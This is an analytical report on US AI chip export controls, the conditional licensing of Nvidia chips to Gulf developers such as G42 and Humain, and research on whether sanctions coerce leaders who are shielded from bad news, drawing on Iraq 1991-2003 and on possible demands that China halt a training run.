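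Kommersant reports that clients of Russia's main cloud platforms increased their use of foreign language models several-fold in 2026. Most of the demand was for Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Russian companies can use these models without training their own, though they still need chips to run them. The foreign models also weaken the commercial case for GigaChat, so Sber's future training budget may depend more on how much the Russian state wants its own model than on what the bank can earn from one.

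## Gulf state developers and conditional access to chips

The United States offered to let state-backed developers in the Gulf buy Nvidia's best chips if they cut ties with China and accepted American supervision. It offered Sberbank no way to regain access to chips. The main case in the Gulf is G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and AI models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, builds data centres and offers an Arabic model called ALLaM.

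### What Washington asked of G42

When the October 2023 rule extended license requirements to most of the Middle East, G42 was using Huawei equipment and held a stake in ByteDance. The rule set a presumption of approval for exports to the region, but Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials were slowing large orders while they reviewed the security risks. Their main worry was that G42 would pass American technology to China.

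G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, dates G42's removal of Huawei equipment and sale of its ByteDance stake to 2024. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

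Microsoft got chips long before G42 did. Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE. In September 2025, the Trump administration let it ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. That is about 5,400 GB300s if Microsoft converted by total processing performance (TPP), or 8,400 if it converted by 16-bit speed.

G42 had to wait until 19 November 2025, the date that Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, gives for its first direct approval. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The TPP of one such allocation is

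35,000 × 56,000 ≈ 2 billion

This is two and a half times the basic cap that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a whole country through 2027.

| Date | Buyer | What Washington allowed or the buyer received |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft, in the UAE | licences under which it installed the equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
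| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | licences for up to 35,000 GB300s each |
| May 2026 | UAE | first delivery under the new partnership, number undisclosed |
| July 2026 | G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | purchases without a licence until 6 April 2027 |

The public accounts describe the security conditions only in broad terms. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) mentions a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards under joint American and Emirati oversight. Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* reports that Peng said G42 had already taken measures against diversion and unauthorised remote access.

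### How the Gulf's models were trained

The Gulf's developers did not have to wait for these licences to train models. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, on up to 4,096 A100s that it rented from Amazon's cloud. The model is dense and saw 3.5 trillion tokens, so the run took

6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The institute reported about 7 million chip-hours, which implies 48% utilisation, a high but believable figure. Falcon-180B therefore used slightly more computation than DeepSeek's V3 did fifteen months later. V3 was a far better model, so a lack of computing power wasn't what held Falcon back in 2023.

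G42 trained the first Jais model, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion parameters, on a supercomputer in California that it had paid the American chip company Cerebras to build. Because the chips stayed in the United States, G42 didn't need a licence to export them to the Emirates. In September 2025, G42 and the state-funded Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI released K2 Think, a reasoning model. Its developers avoided pre-training by starting from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and they served the finished model on Cerebras hardware. Humain launched its chatbot with a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM in August 2025, three months before it received its licence, so that model can't have been trained on the licensed chips either.

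The Falcon models got smaller after the 2023 rule, but the compute used to train the largest ones did not fall. Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, had 34 billion parameters and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. That took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the same as Falcon-180B. The institute had moved to smaller models trained on more text, as many developers did, because such models are cheaper to run. Its largest training runs still did not grow for twenty months, while American ones grew about tenfold. The slow licences may have contributed, although the institute could have kept renting larger clusters from American clouds if it had been willing to pay for them.

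G42 could train much larger models with the chips it is now allowed to buy. Running 90% of the time at 40% utilisation, 35,000 GB300s would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day at 16 bits. They could repeat the Falcon-180B run in a day and a half or complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks. No Gulf developer has announced a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### From training models to renting out chips

The licences have had a clearer effect on where companies run models. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and others. G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI. At full load, the campus would use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

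Humain also sells most of its newest capacity to foreign customers. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts added in October 2026 were for an unnamed American customer. The Californian start-up Luma AI decided to run its video models in Saudi Arabia soon after Humain received its licence. Its chief executive said in Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* that the approvals had removed "the biggest uncertainty". But Humain had just led a $900 million investment in Luma, so the move is weak evidence of what customers would do without Saudi money.

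Gulf plans to buy chips kept growing while the licences were pending. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. According to the American radio station KFGO, Humain said on the day of its approval that it planned to buy 600,000 chips, of which its licence covered 6%.

The first chips arrived about a year after the agreement. Peng said in January 2026 that they would arrive within two months, but the UAE's ambassador to Washington did not announce their arrival until 8 May, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The ambassador didn't say how many there were or who received them. These were not the country's first advanced Nvidia chips, since Microsoft already had thousands there.

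By then chips may no longer have been the main bottleneck. The ambassador expected the first 200 megawatts of the campus to come online "very soon", but in October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described this phase as almost finished. Iranian drones had struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in the war between the United States and Iran. Stan (2026) writes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the Emirati government is now replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites because Iran named the campus as a target. Any estimate of how far the controls set the Gulf back in 2026 has to separate their effect from the war's.

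### Why G42 complied

G42 could meet Washington's 2024 demands within months and at a manageable expense by replacing its Huawei equipment and selling its stake in ByteDance to another investor. In return, it could hope to get chips that no one else could supply. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering Gulf buyers only small numbers of its older Ascend 910Bs, and a US warning about Ascend chips in May 2025 had made even those risky for a company that wanted to buy from Nvidia.

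The Emirati government also had no domestic chipmaker to protect. Huawei gains customers when Beijing turns down Nvidia chips, whereas refusing them would only have left Abu Dhabi with less computing capacity. In May 2026, the ambassador described the choice bluntly, saying "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying".

It is less certain that G42 got the chips because it cut ties with China. The company had done most of what Washington asked by the spring of 2024, but for another year and a half only its American partner received chips. During that time Donald Trump returned to office and the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. CoinGape notes that companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon have ties to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump, though this doesn't show that those ties influenced the licences. Removing Huawei's equipment was probably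 necessary for the approval but not sufficient.

The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), justifies later favours differently, citing the UAE's investments, its part in the war against Iran and its own export controls. A government that wanted to copy G42's success would find it hard to tell which of these it had to offer.

### How complete the break with China is

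After the sale of the ByteDance stake, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, reportedly took over the fund through which G42 had invested in China. If so, G42 itself met the demand, but the investments stayed under the same chairman. Outside G42, the UAE's two main phone companies built much of their 5G networks with Huawei.

K2 Think shows that a developer that has removed Chinese hardware can still use Chinese technology, in this case the published weights of the Chinese model Qwen. Using them broke no publicly known American condition, and Washington's concern is about technology moving from the Gulf to China. The university nevertheless built the second version of K2 Think, in January 2026, on its own model.

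The greater concern is who uses the American chips. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear G42 could end up renting its computing power to China. BIS keeps an export control presence in the UAE, and inspectors can count chips at a few known sites far more easily than they can trace thousands through resellers. But, as in South-East Asia, counting the chips doesn't show who rents them.

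Most of the public evidence that G42 complies with American legal requirements comes from people with an interest in the company. In ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*, Smith credits G42 with "enormous progress" in meeting those requirements. He would know more about this than most outsiders, but he sits on G42's board, and Microsoft, his employer, owns part of the company.

### Leverage after delivery

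The US government can't easily take back chips that it has let G42 buy, but G42 still needs many more. In January 2026 Peng expected the campus to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter. At roughly 2 kilowatts per GB300, including cooling, even 200 megawatts would power 100,000 chips, nearly three times as many as G42's November 2025 licence allowed.

The July rule removed that limit for G42 and Core42. It also let Emirati government agencies and eight American companies operating in the country, including Microsoft and OpenAI, buy advanced chips without a licence. The agencies' exemption doesn't cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. The rule doesn't name the Technology Innovation Institute, and it is unclear whether a government research centre counts as an agency. Nor does it name Aleria, an Emirati company that agreed in March 2026 to buy Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips,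 so Aleria presumably still needs licences. So does Humain, because the rule covers only the UAE.

G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it or G42 becomes a US company. The deadline gives Washington a reason to check how G42 has behaved. But the exemption sets no limit on quantity, so if G42 is unsure of renewal, it has an incentive to buy as many chips as it can before the deadline. As written, the expiry affects new exports and transfers, so chips already installed would presumably keep running.

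The November 2026 rule gave BIS some control over those chips too, because, as the National Law Review notes, its limit on renting to Chinese companies can apply to chips already in place. The July exemption doesn't override that limit, which is in part 744 of the export regulations. G42 would therefore need a licence to rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of 0.6% of its 2025 allocation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November rule also kept the licence requirement for Emirati buyers that BIS has not approved in advance.

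The Emirates have leverage of their own. They have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, they host American military bases, and two of G42's shareholders, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, have influence in Washington. Cutting G42 off would also hurt American companies that plan to run their models in Abu Dhabi. These ties make the threat of a complete cut-off less credible, although BIS could still delay shipments.

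The demand attached to the April deadline is much harder to meet than the one G42 met in 2024. American export lawyers don't know what becoming a US company would require, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might have to register in an American state, place sensitive operations under a separate American board, or sell a majority of its shares. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

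A sale to American owners would secure the chips but damage G42's business of offering governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", computing that stays under their own legal control. American authorities with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the sovereign AI offer. Abu Dhabi would also lose control of its main AI developer, a concession Washington did not ask for when G42 removed its Huawei equipment.

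## Whether leaders shielded from bad news comply

G42 gave up its Huawei equipment because its owners understood what Washington wanted and expected chips in return. The controls on China don't specify what China would have to do to get chips. For the controls to change the minds of China's leaders, those leaders also have to know how much the controls hurt, and officials who fear for their careers have reasons to understate the harm.

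### Denial and coercion

The political scientist Robert Pape's distinction between economic sanctions and strategic embargoes fits the chip controls well. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reserves the term "economic sanctions" for measures that inflict economic loss to make a government change its political behaviour. A strategic embargo withholds critical goods to prevent or delay an improvement in the target's military capabilities. He does not count embargoes as coercive because the target can't end them by doing what the other side asks.

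By this definition, most of the chip controls on China are a strategic embargo. The United States justifies them by what China could do with the chips, and its rules list no concession that would end them. These controls work by denying China capability, so their effect doesn't depend on what its leaders believe. A cluster with slow links, for example, trains models slowly even if the head of state thinks it is fast.

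A leader's beliefs still affect how a country adapts to being denied chips. Officials who overrate domestic chips may turn away foreign ones, as Chinese regulators did in 2025 after consulting domestic chipmakers. This can worsen the shortage, so export controls can be more effective when leaders are poorly informed.

Coercion can easily fail because it requires the leader to know the consequences of defiance, understand what the other side wants, and trust that complying will bring relief. Even then, he may refuse because he thinks the goal is worth the consequences. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that his officials hid bad news from him.

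### How bad news gets lost

In his 1998 book on the political economy of dictatorship, the economist Ronald Wintrobe argues that a dictator can command praise but can't find out whether people mean it. His example, in the chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma*, is the Roman emperor Nero, who often entered musical contests and was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so a more powerful dictator may have more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe argues from rational choice theory and doesn't estimate how much information rulers miss.

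Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. In it, a popular ruler always receives public support, and an unpopular one receives it with probability q, which rises with repression. If p is the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone speaks, then after a show of support the chance is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40% chance that he is popular. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler would be applauded 10% of the time, applause raises his estimate to 87%. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler would be applauded 90% of the time, it raises his estimate to only 43%, so he has learned almost nothing. He must then choose between ordering a crackdown that may be unnecessary and risking a revolt he could have prevented. The model predicts that he will order the crackdown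 if the regime is very repressive, because he no longer believes the applause and his security forces are ready. At moderate levels of repression, he may trust the applause and risk a revolt. Gehlbach and colleagues see Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian ruler jeered by a crowd in Bucharest four days before his death in 1989, as someone who took that risk and was wrong.

The ruler in this model knows how much fear distorts what he hears and corrects for it. A leader who knew that his officials always reported half the damage from sanctions, for example, could double their figure. Filtering does the most harm when he doesn't know how much is missing, or when the amount varies from one official to the next.

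Rulers can also make the problem worse by the people they hire. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler choosing a chief adviser. A capable adviser is better at judging which threats to the ruler are serious, so he is also better at judging when a plot would succeed and is worth joining. Weak and vulnerable dictators therefore prefer mediocre but loyal advisers. The model doesn't estimate how often dictators choose badly, and in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise estimates.

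How a government is organised also affects whether its leader hears bad news. Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) combines a new cross-national data set with case studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States to explain why leaders start conflicts they go on to lose. He argues that leaders get better information from institutions that bring many agencies into the discussion and let them share what they know. These institutions also make it easier for officials to punish the leader politically, so many leaders do without them. When China clashed with the Soviet Union, for example, Chinese diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was as severe as Mao Zedong thought, but Jost finds that the institutions of the time kept these doubts from reaching him.

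This theory is about war, where much of the important information is secret, but it suggests that who attends leaders' meetings about chips may matter. Leaders would probably get a different account from the industry ministry and Huawei alone than if engineers who had tried to train a model were also there. Jost's cases include democracies, which is a reason not to treat filtering as a problem only in dictatorships.

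Economic statistics offer a way to measure how much officials distort what they report. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared the growth that Chinese provinces reported with their electricity use, which is harder to fake and matters less for promotion. Reported growth rose relative to electricity use in years when a province changed its leaders, when good figures most help ambitious officials. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez made a similar comparison across countries using satellite measurements of light at night. He estimates that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so a country whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%.

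Neither study shows that leaders believe the false figures. Martínez compares night-time light with published statistics, which a government may inflate for the public at home and abroad while keeping accurate ones for itself. Leaders can also look for better measures. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, said in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by electricity, rail freight and bank lending because the official output figures were "man-made". The 35% figure also does not transfer to chips. Officials can exaggerate growth for years, but a failed training run is harder to hide because it leaves the developer without a model.

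### A threshold for compliance

A simple calculation shows how filtering raises the price of coercion. The numbers are invented and come from none of these studies. Suppose the true cost of defying a demand is 10, the leader values defiance at 6, and a share f of the cost never reaches him. He complies only if

10 × (1 − f) > 6

With perfect information, the leader complies because the true cost of 10 exceeds his threshold of 6. He stops complying once f, the share of the cost hidden from him, reaches 0.4. At f = 0.5 he sees a cost of only 5, and the true cost would have to exceed 12 before he complied.

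Filtering can also affect what the leader expects to gain from defiance. If officials persuade him that a domestic substitute is nearly ready, he may value defiance at 8 instead of 6. At f = 0.5, the true cost then has to exceed 16 before he complies.

Distrust has the same effect as missing information. If he thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other side will lift the pressure after he complies, he halves the benefit of complying. For a leader who values defiance at 6, sees half the cost and gives relief an even chance, the threshold is

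6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 24

That is four times the threshold for a leader who is fully informed and confident of relief. A government that wants compliance can impose greater losses, or it can try to keep the leader better informed and convince him to trust its promises. In this example, convincing him that relief is certain has the same effect as doubling the losses. It may also be far cheaper, but the government must be able to keep its word.

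The calculation assumes that the leader cares about all the damage. If he can push most of it onto people whose support he doesn't need, he will look from outside like a leader shielded from bad news. Better information wouldn't help, because he would know about the damage and have little reason to care.

### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which rates 70 of 204 attempts between 1914 and 2000, or 34%, as at least partly successful. The book gives each case a score from 1 to 4 for how far the sender achieved its aim and another for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two and counts 9 or more as a success. Two scores of 3 are enough, so "success" can mean a modest contribution to a goal that the sender only partly achieved.

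The success rate of sanctions depends heavily on what the sender wants. Modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time. Attempts to force other major policy changes succeeded 30% of the time, and attempts to stop minor military adventures 21%. In an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Hufbauer extends the count to 224 episodes up to 2014 and still finds a success rate of about a third. In his updated figures, the United States acting alone succeeded in 10 of 19 cases before 1970 but in only 11 of 54 afterwards.

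Pape had re-examined an earlier edition of the same work, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and if there was no more credible explanation for the concession. He attributed 18 of the 40 successes to military force and found no meaningful concession in 8. Another 6 didn't meet his definition of sanctions, and 3 were impossible to judge. That left 5 successes, or 4% of the 115 cases.

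Hufbauer and colleagues put the success rate of sanctions at 34% and Pape puts it at 4%, mostly because they define success differently. Hufbauer and colleagues count cases where sanctions helped, while Pape counts only those where sanctions worked without force. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, defended their approach, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape's stricter test is closer to what people usually mean when they propose sanctions instead of war. But he re-examined only the claimed successes, so his recount could lower the success rate but not raise it.

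Both counts consist largely of sanctions that governments imposed rather than only threatened. A target that expects to lose has good reason to give in at the threat, so the sanctions fall on the more stubborn ones. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, therefore collected threats as well. They searched newspapers and news archives and found 1,412 cases. In 567 of them, the sender only threatened sanctions.

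The target gave in partly or completely in 384 cases, which is 27% of all cases and 37.5% of the 1,024 with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the number to 576, or 41% of all cases and 56% of those with a known outcome. Of these 576, 262 came at the threat stage. By these figures, 46% of the cases that stopped at a threat ended in a concession or a settlement, compared with 37% of those that went on to sanctions.

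| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204, from 1914 to 2000 | aim partly achieved, with a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115, from 1914 to 1990 | significant concession with no better explanation | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412, from 1945 to 2005 | partial or full concession | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues | the same | concession or negotiated settlement | 41% |

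The larger data set has its own bias. Nearly half of its cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape excludes because governments weigh only money in them. Governments also choose whom to threaten, and presumably prefer targets likely to give in. The 46% figure therefore doesn't mean that a new threat against an unwilling great power has an almost even chance of working.

A second study, *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, used the same data to examine when threats work. According to its summary, threats work better as the expected economic cost to the target rises. They also become more effective relative to imposed sanctions when the two sides are less uncertain about each other, which the study measures through their alliance networks. The United States and China are not allies and share few allies, so a threat between them would lack some of this advantage.

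The closest parallel to a demand to stop an AI project may be the effort to keep South Korea and Taiwan from pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Hufbauer credits the mere threat of sanctions with dissuading them, and the economic damage was close to zero in both cases. But both governments depended on the United States for their defence, so they had far more to lose than trade. China and Russia do not depend on the United States in this way.

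### Why autocracies resist

If filtering bad news often kept leaders from complying, sanctions should work less well against autocracies, and they do. Hufbauer and colleagues find that sanctions succeeded in 28% of cases against autocracies and 47% against democracies, but the gap varies a great deal with the sender's goal.

| Sender's goal | Success against autocracies | Success against democracies |
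|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 39% | 69% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 23% | 78% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 33% | 25% |
| Impairing military potential | 37% | 0% |
| Other major policy change | 9% | 29% |

The two rows on policy change are about coercion, and autocracies resist more in both. The row on military potential comes closest to denial, and there autocracies don't resist more. This pattern fits the idea that a leader's beliefs matter for coercion but not for denial. The evidence is thin, though, because only 29 attempts were meant to impair military potential, some of those were part of the world wars, and very few can have been against democracies.

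The difference may also have little to do with information. Autocracies are more often enemies of the country imposing sanctions, and sanctions succeeded in 19% of cases where earlier relations were hostile, compared with 46% where they were cordial. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets also involved force or the threat of it. A hostile leader may expect one concession to bring another demand, even if he is well informed.

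David Lektzian and Mark Souva offered a different explanation in *An Institutional Theory of Sanctions Onset and Success* (2007). They argue that sanctions work when they do political harm to the people whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, those people are a large part of the population, so general economic damage hurts the leader. An autocrat depends on a small group, which he can protect or even enrich by giving it control over scarce goods. Their statistical tests support the view that economic damage is more effective at winning concessions from democracies than from other governments. Selection complicates the comparison, because democracies rarely sanction one another and the disputes in which they do may be unusual.

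In *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright compared autocracies using data from 1960 to 1997. They found that sanctions made personal dictators more likely to lose power, apparently because such rulers pay their supporters with foreign aid and other outside income. Sanctions had little effect on the survival of leaders in single-party and military regimes, which could raise taxes and shift spending towards repression and rewards for supporters. Escribà-Folch and Wright adjusted their estimates because governments tend to sanction rulers who are already in trouble, which would otherwise make sanctions look more effective than they are.

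Their result concerns whether leaders survive sanctions, not whether they comply. A personal dictator might resist even harder because a concession would make him look weak. Filtering alone also doesn't easily explain the result. Personal dictators surround themselves with loyalists and so should be the worst informed, yet sanctions hurt them most. Of the governments behind the developers discussed here, China's is a single-party state, the type whose leaders were least likely to lose power under sanctions.

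All these results depend on statistical choices. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues name selection bias and the sensitivity of findings to the chosen statistical model as two likely reasons why studies of sanctions so often disagree. None of the studies measures what a leader heard. They show that autocracies resist sanctions better, and the filtering of bad news is one of several explanations.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

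Saddam Hussein is the best-documented case of a leader who largely did what sanctions demanded and got no relief. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators could read his government's files and question its officials. The Iraq Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer, published its findings on weapons in 2004. The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a US military study published in 2006, used captured documents and interviews with senior commanders to reconstruct how Saddam and his circle had seen events.

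In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of over 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. The resolution promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so. Both the demand and the promised reward were fairly clear.

Iraq declared part of its arsenal and hid the rest. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed most of what it had hidden, without inviting inspectors and often without good records. The Duelfer report concludes that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year and abandoned its nuclear programme. It also finds that Iraq seems to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

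Iraq kept Al Hakam, a factory that had produced biological agents, and told inspectors that it made animal feed. Until 1995 it denied ever having had an offensive biological programme. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and the government then led inspectors to a large store of documents on his chicken farm. The inspectors had Al Hakam demolished in 1996. In 2003 a scientist still had centrifuge parts and drawings buried in his garden.

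Inspectors could not tell which weapons Iraq had secretly destroyed and which it was still hiding. Each late admission gave them more reason to doubt Iraq's next denial. By the time Iraq had little left to hide, the strongest evidence against it was its past concealment.

The Iraqi Perspectives Project describes a conversation that American intelligence intercepted shortly before the war, in which two Republican Guard officers agreed to remove the words "nerve agents" from their wireless instructions. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the conversation to the Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up. According to the project, the officers were trying to make sure that nothing left over from the old programmes would get Iraq into trouble with the inspectors. Listeners could take the conversation as evidence of compliance or deceit, depending on what they already believed.

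Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt about Iraq's weapons. The Duelfer report finds that he wanted the sanctions lifted but feared Iran and didn't want it to know how weak he was. Some of his commanders thought Iraq still had chemical weapons and were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that it didn't.

Saddam's officials misled him too. The Iraqi Perspectives Project describes a report for 2002–03 in which the commission in charge of arms production listed more than 170 research projects. Officials told the Project's researchers that colleagues had invented progress and drawn up plans for weapons that no one could build. Being honest with Saddam was dangerous. In 1982, when he asked his ministers for frank advice on the war with Iran, the health minister suggested that he step down temporarily, and Saddam had him killed.

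This filtering probably made Saddam overrate his army and what his scientists could do once the sanctions ended. But he evidently knew that the sanctions hurt, since ending them was among his main aims throughout the 1990s, according to the Duelfer report. He could also avoid much of the pain through his government's illegal income, which the report puts at about $11 billion between 1990 and 2003, mostly from oil sales outside UN control and from kickbacks.

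The weak promise of relief was a greater problem. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that the sanctions would stay while Saddam was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that they should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and a 1998 law made his removal American policy. Saddam had good reason to think that full disclosure would expose his weakness to Iran without ending the sanctions. His trust in relief was therefore close to zero, which pushes the threshold in the calculation above towards infinity.

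The Iraqi case is hard to classify as a simple success or failure of sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues list Iraq after the 1991 war among their somewhat successful cases, but point to the enforcement of the no-fly zones. Iraq did disarm, though it had just lost a war, faced inspectors on its territory and suffered repeated air strikes, so sanctions were not the only cause. The United States had demanded disarmament but then failed to recognise it, and its bad information contributed as much to the outcome as Baghdad's.

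### What reaches China's leaders

No study seems to have tested whether shielding leaders from bad news affects how their governments respond to AI chip controls. Past sanctions give a rough idea of how often coercion works, and Iraq shows how it can go wrong, but neither is evidence of what Xi Jinping knows about Huawei's Ascend chips.

He has sources that Saddam lacked. Tencent and Alibaba are listed abroad, publish results every quarter, and have to answer analysts' questions. When Tencent's president said in November 2026 that the new American rule would set everyone in China back, anyone in Beijing could read his remark. A listed company that hid a serious shortage would risk lawsuits from investors, so it has a reason to be honest that a provincial official doesn't have.

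Founders also meet leaders in person. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng attended meetings with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and with Xi that February. Liang had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips. It isn't publicly known whether he repeated this to Xi.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was at the February meeting too. He reportedly told Xi that he was less worried than before about China's lack of domestic chips and operating systems. He may have been sincere, but he was selling the alternative to Nvidia and telling the leadership what it wanted to hear. Four months later he admitted on the front page of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that Huawei's chips were a generation behind America's, but argued that large clusters of them could make up for it.

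Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, in April 2025 that China had to face up to its gaps in AI and overcome its difficulties with advanced chips and basic software, so he knew there was a problem. But the details may not have reached him, such as how often a large Ascend cluster breaks down or why DeepSeek's R2 failed. DeepSeek isn't publicly listed and has never publicly confirmed that failure, which would be awkward to report because officials have encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips.

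Companies can also make the news sound worse than it is. A developer that wants permission to import Nvidia chips, or a bigger share of Huawei's output, gains by exaggerating its shortage. Leaders might still form a reasonable picture if they hear both the buyers' exaggerated complaints and the chipmakers' exaggerated promises.

By 2026, Chinese officials were probably getting bad news with only modest filtering. They made an exception for Nvidia chips in training, so they evidently knew where Huawei's chips were weakest. They still limited imports, and more accurate reports about the damage would probably not have changed their minds.

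China's leaders have also seen Washington relax controls without requiring China to change its AI programme. Washington reversed its H20 ban after lobbying by Nvidia and suspended the Affiliates Rule in a deal over rare earths. The obvious lesson is that counter-pressure and American business interests bring relief, which makes concessions less attractive even to a well-informed leader.

### What a demand to halt a training run would need

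If the United States wanted China to stop a particular training run because it thought the model too dangerous, it would have to add that demand to the existing controls. The controls could slow the run, but they do not require China to stop it.

The demand would have to specify which training must stop. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be a start, but a developer could divide the work into several smaller runs, or continue training a finished model and call the extra training post-training. The demand would therefore have to cover all the training that goes into one model, including reinforcement learning.

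China would then need a way to prove it had complied. A developer can stop a run within minutes and restart it just as fast from a saved checkpoint, so faking a stop is much easier than faking the destruction of a missile. Electricity use would not show whether training had stopped, since the same chips could be answering users' questions. Inspectors would probably need access to the cluster's logs or to its network traffic, which differs between training and inference. They would also have to visit often. Meituan's run of about 10²⁵ operations seems to have taken little more than a month, so a developer could complete a run of that size between quarterly inspections.

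China's suspicion of tracking features in Nvidia's chips suggests that it would resist this kind of access. But if it stopped the training run without witnesses, it would repeat Iraq's mistake of 1991. American officials would have only China's word that the run had stopped, and would probably treat the next unexplained cluster as evidence of cheating.

Relief is the hardest part to design. The natural reward for a government short of chips is more chips, but these would help it train the next model. Coercion requires a control that the sender is willing to lift, which conflicts with denial because denial works best if the control stays. The conflict was smaller with G42, because Washington was content for it to have the chips once it had cut its ties with China. For a Chinese developer, the United States could offer chips suited to inference, or relief unrelated to AI, such as lower tariffs.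 It could release part of the reward after each verified month without the training run. Even then, Chinese officials would remember the H20 and wonder whether the next administration would honour the deal.

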